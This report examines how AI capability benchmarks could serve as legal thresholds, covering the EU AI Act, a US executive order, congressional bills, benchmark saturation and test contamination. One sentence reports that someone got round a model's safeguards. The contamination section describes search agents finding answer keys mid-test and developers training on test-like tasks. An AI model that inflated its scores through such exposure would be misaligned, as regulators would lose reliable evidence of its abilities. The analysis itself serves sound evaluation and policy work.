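# Benchmark saturation, contamination and versioning in legally binding AI capability tests

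## How a test score comes to carry a legal duty

AI capability tests, which researchers usually call benchmarks and use to compare systems, are sets of tasks that evaluators give to an AI model to find out what it can do, such as write working software or break into a computer network. Governments have begun to take an interest in using them to decide when legal duties apply. Some of the harms that worry lawmakers could come only from very capable models, so it makes sense for certain duties, such as notifying a regulator or letting outside experts examine the model before release, to begin at a certain level of ability, and to use a test to show whether a model has reached it. The score then has legal consequences, because a dangerous model that falls a few points short of the threshold can be released unexamined, while a developer whose model just reaches it can face months of extra work.

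Laws stay in force for years, longer than most AI tests remain useful. Models reach the top score, learn the answers in training, or stay in use long after evaluators have abandoned the version of the test on which a regulator judged them. Anyone who wants to base a legal duty on a test has to plan for these problems, and that planning is at an early stage. As of December 2026, the European Union has a legal capability threshold in force but no test for it. The United States government has ordered a classified test, and what follows from the result is formally voluntary.

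### From ability to duty

Suppose a country requires any developer whose model has a time horizon of three hours or more to notify a regulator and let outside evaluators examine the model before release.

The law in this example is hypothetical, but it uses a real measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025 to express a model's ability in human working time. Evaluators record how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, then run the model on the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the evaluators can fit a curve that predicts the chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a three-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the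 model may need only ten minutes for them. It will still fail at some tasks that take a person twenty minutes.

Three hours is the *capability threshold* in this law: the level of ability at which the duty begins, stated independently of any one test. Nobody can look at a model and see its time horizon, so the regulator needs a test. Say that version 1 has 100 tasks, twenty at each of five lengths from 45 minutes to 12 hours. The regulator also needs a *protocol*, which fixes everything about how evaluators run the test: the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the software around the model. Here the model gets one attempt at each task, and its *score* is the number of tasks it solves. Somebody then has to work out which score on version 1 stands for a three-hour horizon. That number is the *cut score*. If a model reaches it, the regulator issues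 a *determination*, an official finding that the model is above the threshold, and the duty begins. (Some laws skip the official finding and leave developers to work out for themselves that they have a duty.)

To find the cut score, the regulator needs a formula relating a model's horizon to its chance of success. A simple one is enough here, in which a model with a horizon of *h* hours solves a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). This gives one half when *t* equals *h*, as it should, though real curves are messier. Suppose that a few years later the regulator introduces version 2, which drops the 45-minute tasks as too easy and adds twenty 24-hour tasks. A model with a horizon of exactly three hours would score as follows.

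| Human time per task | Chance of success | Expected solves, version 1 | Expected solves, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 80% | 16.0 | – |
| 1.5 hours | 67% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 hours | 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 hours | 33% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 12 hours | 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 24 hours | 11% | – | 2.2 |
| All 100 tasks | | 50 | 36 |

The cut score for the same threshold is 50 on version 1 and 36 on version 2. If the legislature had written "50 out of 100" into the statute instead of the threshold, the law would have stopped covering a model with a three-hour horizon when version 2 came in, even though the model had not changed. Solving 50 tasks on version 2 takes a six-hour horizon, so the new tasks would have doubled the horizon at which the duty begins, without a vote in the legislature.

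A change of protocol can raise a model's score even if the tasks stay the same. If a model with a three-hour horizon gets two attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved when either attempt works, its score on version 1 rises from 50 to about 70. That figure treats the attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once is somewhat more likely to fail it again, so the real gain would be smaller. Scores also vary by chance: on a single run of version 1, a model whose horizon is exactly three hours will score between 41 and 59 about 95% of the time, and a little less than half the time it will fall below the cut score.

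The two numbers must be defended in different ways. The three-hour figure is a political choice about how much ability is too much to leave unsupervised, and a legislature can argue for it, while the figure of fifty is a finding about one set of tasks under one protocol.

Writing a bare score into the law ties the duty to a test that may be useless in a few years. A score still has advantages over a "level of ability". A developer can check a score more directly, and a regulator who may reset the cut score with every new version of the test could also move the ability threshold and describe the change as maintenance. Nor can the threshold be completely separated from the test. A time horizon depends on which tasks went into it and on how skilled the people were whose times the evaluators recorded. A threshold of "three hours" also means little until the law names the kind of work, since a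 model's horizon in programming may be far from its horizon in laboratory biology. These problems seem to be reasons to define the ability threshold with more care, rather than to replace it with a score.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties for model developers on those with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can handle many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that developers of the most advanced models must notify it when they know they are developing one, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

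Entry into this class depends first on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". In the Commission's online edition of the Act, point 64 of *Article 3* defines these as capabilities that equal or surpass those recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition names no particular test, so in the terms used above it is a capability threshold. The threshold is relative to the frontier and rises whenever somebody trains a better model. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, a rulebook that most of the relevant developers have signed, wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties.

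*Article 51*, in the same Commission edition, sets out two ways a model can enter the class that carries the duties. Under paragraph 1(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Paragraph 3 lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's updated text shows no change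 to Article 51.

Paragraph 1(a) of Article 51 mentions benchmarks but does not name any. The article specifies no tasks, protocol or score, and its only number is an amount of computing power, or "compute", which does not measure ability. The legislators acknowledged this in *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, where they described training compute as one of several relevant approximations for what a model can do. They called for an initial threshold that the EU would adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

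Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* lists three attractions of compute as a stand-in for capability: officials can measure it, a developer knows the figure before training starts, and it is tied to expensive hardware. But it also notes that a company can arrange its training to stay under the threshold, that better algorithms get more ability out of each operation, and that further training of a finished model can add abilities without crossing the threshold. It concludes that any such trigger, including a classified capability test, should serve as a first screen, followed by tests for specific dangerous abilities. That seems right for compute. For a capability test, it depends on how good the test is, which a regulator can't know without examining how the test degrades over time.

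The Commission's own decisions under paragraph 1(b) rest on Annex XIII. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the annex has seven entries:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or a proxy such as its cost or energy use
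- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to
- its impact on the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The Commission must take all of these into account, but the annex gives no weights and includes a figure only in the entry on market impact. It therefore does not establish whether a very high benchmark score would be enough.

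Detailed criteria for designating systemic-risk models could fill the gap, but the Commission has put them off. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the Commission "de-prioritized" them for the year. The Commission did prioritize a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which adds that de-prioritized rules may still be adopted in 2026.

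At least one detailed proposal exists, in a study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published. The study applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated scores to one or a few combined ones, to a varied set of existing benchmarks. It then uses the combined measure to identify models with high-impact capabilities. This would give the Act a test for those capabilities, which it now only defines. The proposal has no legal force, and a combined measure would still depend on its underlying benchmarks, each of which can become less informative over time.

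The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on capability grounds. A claim that it has is circulating online, but no published decision supports it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to confidentiality, so a designation should appear in the public record.

The duties apply to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Three weeks later its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets out how the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models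 on its behalf, and how it opens proceedings that can end in a fine. For now, whether a model is regulated depends mostly on a calculation about its training.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, together with several White House offices, 60 days to build two things.

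The order provides for a "classified benchmarking process", in which the agencies measure AI models' cyber abilities and decide how strong these must be for a model to count as a "covered frontier model". It also provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Their early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A separate part of the order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

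Unlike the AI Act, the order starts with a test. It gives no public statement of the ability that the test stands for, beyond the words "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set the threshold as part of building the benchmark, so the capability threshold and the cut score may well be the same number. If the NSA later swaps in harder tasks, the order doesn't specify what should stay constant. The invented legislature that wrote "50 out of 100" into its statute has the same problem. The order also assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials, but it is unclear whether the director determines the threshold, the status of each model, or both.

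On paper, all this binds only the agencies. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for any mandatory licence or permit, and under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The president probably had to rule out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress authorising it.

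Events have made it harder to believe that "voluntary" is meant literally. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes them in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and wrote that it did so at the government's request. By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner thinks a company that has seen a competitor lose its product will treat a government request as an order.

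This is persuasive as an account of pressure on companies, but much weaker as evidence that a test result carries legal weight in the United States, because no test seems to have played a part. The agencies' deadline for the benchmark was 1 August, seven weeks after the export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the newsletter Transformer attributed the Anthropic decision to a report from Amazon that someone had got round the model's safeguards, and criticised the government for acting without formal testing or agreed thresholds. The strongest action the US government has taken against a model because of its abilities therefore happened outside the procedure that the president had just ordered.

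The administration finished the framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models the framework covers as an open question. The framework does exclude open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary arrangement with American companies was never likely to cover them.

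### Laws in force and bills before Congress

Neither the AI Act nor the executive order specifies a benchmark and a cut score, and no other law in force seems to do so. California's frontier AI law of 2025 counts training operations, like the EU's presumption, but sets its threshold at 10^26. The triggers that a company can check today are counts of operations, revenue or users. No public law contains a complete capability test, which would have a stated threshold, a named test, a protocol that someone outside the regulator can review and a rule for replacing the test once it is saturated or contaminated. Most of this subject is therefore about how to design such a test, and the evidence comes from how AI tests have performed outside the law and how regulators in other fields have managed their own tests.

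The main bills in the US Congress would not change this much, judging by descriptions from their sponsors and outside analysts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" among its key terms. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with state laws in California, New York and Illinois and lists a revenue threshold for frontier developers among the differences. The draft provides for federal testing of models, but as a voluntary programme. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, so a state that wanted to try its own capability test would probably have to wait.

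Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which LegiScan lists as in committee. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes tiers of duties, each adding to those below, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. That power depends on what a model can do, but the Secretary would judge whether there is an emergency rather than apply a fixed capability threshold.

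An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes furthest on testing. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would run a compulsory programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and companies that don't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. A system again counts as "advanced" if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

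The Senate bill covers a company because of the computing power it used, before any test takes place, and then requires it to hand its model over for testing. The House texts look similar, but they use audits instead of government tests and include revenue in the trigger. This approach is easier to draft because nobody needs a cut score to decide whom the law covers. If the test were saturated or contaminated, the Department of Energy would still be examining the right companies, but it would learn little about their models. Where the score itself decides who is covered, as the American order provides for covered frontier models, such a test leads to wrong decisions about coverage.

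## Saturation: when a test stops separating models

Saturation is the easiest way to see that a test has become less useful. As models improve, the best ones all score so close to the top that the differences between their scores could be due to chance. The test still works just as well on weaker models, but it gives almost no information about the strongest ones, which are the main concern of a law on dangerous capabilities. Whether this matters legally depends on where the capability threshold lies, and some saturated tests still work well for enforcing a law.

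### Defining and measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. This is stricter than the usage common in the field, where people have often called a benchmark saturated once models score highly on it or match humans. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

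To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error, the typical size of its variation due to chance. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. They count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high.

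A benchmark's saturation index depends heavily on how one estimates the noise in its scores. The usual standard error for a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison, which makes the estimated noise much larger. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 200-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. Their method gives an index of 0.77, which is high saturation, while the usual formula gives 0.03, which is low. When they tried the usual formula on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. A ranking is good enough for research, but if a law retired a test whenever its index passed 0.7, the choice of formula would often decide whether the test was retired.

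Another limitation for legal use is that the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models scoring 30% can get the same index value as five models scoring 99%.

### How common it is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them drawn from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band.

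The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when all the properties were analysed together. The figure for young benchmarks seems more important for a legislature, because a test that lawmakers choose while drafting a bill may be saturated before the law takes effect.

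Size was the other consistent predictor, with benchmarks that had more questions being less saturated. Part of this effect comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, but using larger tests is still sound advice. Benchmarks written by experts also resisted saturation better than others of similar age, though this evidence is only suggestive because the groups differed in age and crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be the oldest.

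Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference. The authors suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a familiar type of question, even when they can't see the questions themselves. This is plausible, but the sample had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Secrecy is also meant to keep leaked questions from inflating scores. It is safest for a regulator to assume that a secret test will still need replacing.

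### Other reasons for scores to bunch together

Sometimes the top scores are close together because models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself: if a benchmark properly measures a well-defined ability, scores near the ceiling show that models have that ability. If a regulator's threshold is exactly that ability, the regulator then knows that the models meet it and doesn't need a harder test.

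A benchmark rarely covers everything its name suggests, so a model can evidently saturate it without having mastered the job. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the real work its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original time-horizon suite (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

Faulty questions can also stop scores from rising. If the answer key is wrong for six questions out of 200, a model that gets everything right will score 194, and strong models will gather just below that. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, had a similar fault. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI found many of the tasks models most often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. A regulator who took such a ceiling for the limit of the models' ability would underestimate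 them.

Finally, models may get similar scores because they all lack the same capability. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and it can end suddenly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) conference slides on the study, gives the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, where better model designs ended the stagnation.

A later version, ARC-AGI-3, shows how quickly this can happen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. Those scores were so close together that the saturation index would very likely have rated the benchmark as saturated on its first day. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified. A regulator that had retired the test in March because it didn't separate the leading models would have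 missed the rise from under 1% to 100%.

The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a protocol adapted to OpenAI's models. Under the standard protocol, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The test had therefore reached its ceiling under one protocol but still separated two of the strongest models under the other, so any claim that a test is saturated must specify how the evaluators ran it.

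### Why the position of the threshold matters

The hypothetical law described earlier imposes duties on models with a time horizon of three hours or more. Suppose the regulator enforces it with 200 tasks that each take a skilled person one hour. Under the simple formula used earlier, a model with a horizon of *h* hours solves each task with probability *h*/(*h* + 1). The binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, then gives the range of scores to expect from a single run.

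| Model's time horizon | Expected score out of 200 | Range covering about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 120 | 106–133 |
| 3 hours | 150 | 138–162 |
| 6 hours | 171 | 161–181 |
| 50 hours | 196 | 192–199 |
| 100 hours | 198 | 195–200 |
| 200 hours | 199 | 197–200 |

Doubling from three hours to six adds 21 points to the expected score, while doubling from 100 hours to 200 adds one point.

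If the leading models all have horizons between 100 and 200 hours, this test can't rank them, so it is saturated. Saturation makes no difference to the three-hour law, which has a cut score of 150. A model with half the required horizon would reach 150 less than once in ten thousand runs, and one with twice the required horizon would miss it less than once in ten thousand. The regulator could keep using the test for years, as long as nothing else went wrong with it.

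If the legislature had set the threshold at 100 hours, the cut score would be 198. A model with a 50-hour horizon would reach that score in about a quarter of runs and be subject to duties that shouldn't apply to it. A model with a 200-hour horizon would miss it in about 8% of runs and avoid them. If the answer key were wrong for two tasks, a model would have to solve all the others to reach 198. If it were wrong for three, no model could reach 198 and the duties would never apply.

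Repeated runs would be of limited help, because running the same tasks again mostly produces the same successes and failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A better remedy is to add tasks near the threshold, where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the score. For a threshold of 100 hours, those tasks would take a person about 100 hours, and they are slow and expensive to build.

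A threshold set relative to the frontier will eventually reach the ceiling of any particular test, wherever it starts, because it rises as the best models improve. The EU defines high-impact capabilities this way, so a test for them has to compare each model with the leading ones. On the 200-task test, a model with a 100-hour horizon would tie with or beat a 200-hour model in about 40% of runs. When the leading model's horizon was six hours, a model with a three-hour horizon would have tied with or beaten it in fewer than 1% of runs.

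Saturation can also widen the group that the law covers. If the leading model reaches 1,000 hours, it will still score about 200, and last year's 100-hour models will still look equal to it. If the EU used a saturated benchmark as its test, the group could grow every year beyond the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters of the Code of Practice had in mind, as weaker developers reached the same ceiling.

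### Ruling a model in or out

A regulator may want a test to show that a model is above a threshold, which evaluators call ruling it in, or below it, which they call ruling it out. Saturation affects these differently. In the example, a score of 150 is compatible with horizons from about 2.2 to 4.2 hours, at 95% confidence. A score of 199 is compatible with anything from about 35 hours to nearly 8,000. That score easily rules the model in for a three-hour threshold, but it can't rule the model in or out for a threshold of 100 or 1,000 hours.

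Many tests for dangerous abilities measure something that is necessary for harm but not sufficient. A model that can't answer questions about handling viruses is unlikely to be much help to someone who wants to make a weapon, so a low score is reassuring. A high score shows that the model knows the answers, but not that it could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Once every new model scores near the top, developers lose that reassurance but still have no proof that the models are dangerous.

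Some developers have responded by treating a model as if it were above the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. In February 2026 OpenAI similarly classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, while acknowledging in the model's system card (the safety report published with it) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

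Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the company's cyber tests as saturated. This did not lead to a new classification because Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities. The model had also saturated most of the automated tests for autonomous AI research, which did have a formal threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached that threshold, mainly on the basis of a survey of its own staff.

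A company can make choices like these under its own policy, but a government needs a legal basis to impose a duty. Failing to show that a model is safe is different from finding that it is above the threshold. A statute could specify in advance what happens when a test is inconclusive.

If the law treats an inconclusive result as above the threshold, it will cover every strong model once the test saturates, including harmless ones, and developers will have a reason to pay for better tests. If it treats an inconclusive result as below the threshold, the law gradually stops applying as the test saturates, and the developers who benefit have no reason to want a better test. Treating inconclusive results as above the threshold seems better when the duty is light, such as notifying a regulator or allowing an outside examination. It is harder to defend when the result triggers a ban on release,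 because the ban could last until somebody builds a new test.

If a law doesn't address saturation, officials are left with a high score and no agreed meaning for it. Akhtar and Reuel warn in their slides that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They think the worst case is a saturated benchmark that never measured the ability well, because people may then believe the test has settled a question about capability.

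### METR's suite near its ceiling

At the end of January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a test suite it had expanded partly by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on the three months to February already described the new suite as "now nearly saturated".

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the near-saturation of the task suite. It had only 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR also had only rough guesses of how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks.

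The upper end of that interval is more than twelve times the lower end, but the result would still have been adequate for the three-hour law because the whole interval lies above three hours. With a threshold of eight, 24 or 48 hours, the regulator could not have determined whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it. In May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A law with a 20-hour threshold would then have relied on a test that its own makers considered unreliable at that threshold.

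Requiring high reliability would make the problem worse. A legislature might reasonably care about the tasks a model completes 99% of the time, rather than half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Longer tasks may also stop separating the strongest models. Cotra points out that a year of human work is usually a collection of shorter jobs that different people could do in parallel, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tiny tasks. If so, a model that can handle jobs of about 80 hours may be able to make progress on projects of almost any size. The time horizon would then no longer be a good scale for the strongest models, and a legal threshold of, say, 1,000 hours would have no clear meaning. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, because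 breaking a large project into separate pieces is itself a long and difficult job.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 under a title that describes AI research abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

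The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models again. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite whose longest tasks are four times as long as those models can finish today would saturate in about seven months, which is less time than many regulators take to consult on a rule.

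The new suite leaves models more room to improve, but it is less precise because its human times are mostly estimates. It also has few tasks that depend on judgement, which METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Tasks with a checkable answer are the easiest to defend in court, but models are saturating them fastest. Models still have plenty of room to improve on open-ended tasks, but a developer who disputed a determination could ask why a particular group of researchers should decide what counts as a useful design.

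Uncertainty about human times affects even the older kind of task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens METR's intervals by 14%. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models in general are improving than of whether a particular model has passed a given number of hours, and a determination has to rest on the number of hours.

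## Contamination: when a score reflects exposure to the test

Contamination is a model's exposure to test material, in training or during the test, that changes its score without changing the ability tested. People often compare it to a student seeing the exam paper in advance, though a developer may not know that its model has seen the test. A contaminated test can give a regulator wrong information about any model, whereas a saturated test gives too little information about the strongest ones.

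The invented three-hour law shows how contamination can affect a legal result. Version 1 of its test has 100 tasks and a cut score of 50. Suppose the answers to 15 of the tasks, three at each length, leak onto the web, and any model trained on them solves all 15. The table compares a model with a two-hour horizon, which the law should not cover, to one with a four-hour horizon, which it should.

| What happens to the 15 tasks | Cut score | Two-hour model: expected score | Chance of reaching the cut | Four-hour model: expected score | Chance of reaching the cut |
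|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never leak | 50 | 42 | 4% | 56 | 92% |
| They leak and nobody notices | 50 | 51 | 60% | 62 | over 99% |
| The regulator marks them as failures | 50 | 36 | under 1% | 47 | 31% |
| The regulator drops them and lowers the cut | 42.5 | 36 | 5% | 47 | 88% |

If a leak goes unnoticed, the result is a false positive, and the two-hour model will probably be given duties meant for stronger models. Marking the leaked tasks as failures produces a false negative, because the four-hour model could have solved many of them without the leak. Dropping the leaked tasks and lowering the cut score works almost as well as a clean test, but only if the regulator knows which tasks leaked.

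Contamination of another developer's model can also cause a false negative if the threshold is relative to the frontier. A leading model with a three-hour horizon that has seen the same 15 tasks will score about 57, and a clean model would need a horizon of about four hours and twenty minutes to match it.

### Forms of exposure

The simplest form of contamination is the presence of a test question or its answer in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark's logic puzzles there, word for word. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the mistake.

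Near-copies are more common. They state the same problem in different words or code, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues examined all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of the much larger initial training text. They found near-copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of about 76% of the competition problems in their CodeForces test.

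A developer can also train a model on the same type of task as the test without copying any test questions. If the developer knows that a regulator tests hacking ability with a certain kind of puzzle, it can generate thousands of similar puzzles to train on.

Finally, a model that can search the web or a code repository may find the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available search agent, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which uses medical exam questions, the agent came across the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found the answer, and 79% of the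 time one step later. Search results that only pointed to the benchmark gave no consistent advantage.

### Practice and real ability

Whether exposure counts as contamination depends on whether the model's underlying ability has changed, and counting copies of test questions in the training data can't show that. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the half it hadn't trained on. On a separate test built from detective stories, its accuracy stayed at about 28%. They call this "shallow generalization", meaning the model got better at MuSR but not at the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is weak, because random guessing on the detective test scores about 24%, and a test that hard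 might not detect a modest improvement.

The coding experiment is harder to interpret. Training on near-copies of half of MBPP raised the score on the other half by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies raised the score on the copied half by 17 points, but it barely raised the score on the other half and didn't raise the HumanEval score. The model seems to have learned answers from the exact copies and something about writing short Python programs from the near-copies.

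A model trained on thousands of such tasks may therefore be more able, and a regulator would then be wrong to dismiss its score as contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a related objection to their own work: developers may aim to bring every common task into training, and a model that has practised them all is useful however it learned them. Likewise, a model that has learned to break into networks by repetition is still dangerous, because it can break into them.

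A regulator needs to know how far the improvement extends. If the law is about software engineering, a 12-point gain on short exercises proves little, and the regulator should test the model on new tasks drawn from the whole range of work the law covers. If the gain also appears on those tasks, it reflects ability, whatever the model trained on. This is another reason for a statute to specify the kind of work, because otherwise nobody can distinguish practice from contamination.

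Search raises the same problem. Valyu, a commercial research agent, found no pages containing both the question and the answer for the first 100 questions in MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. It found such pages for 78% of questions on PubMedQA, which draws its questions from abstracts in the PubMed database of medical papers. Wang and colleagues count this as leakage, which is right if the test is meant to measure unaided reasoning. But a competent researcher would also find the relevant paper. If the law is meant to address what somebody could achieve with the agent's help, a published paper that any user's agent could find is arguably part of the ability, though an answer key posted by a test maker is not.

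### Detection methods and their blind spots

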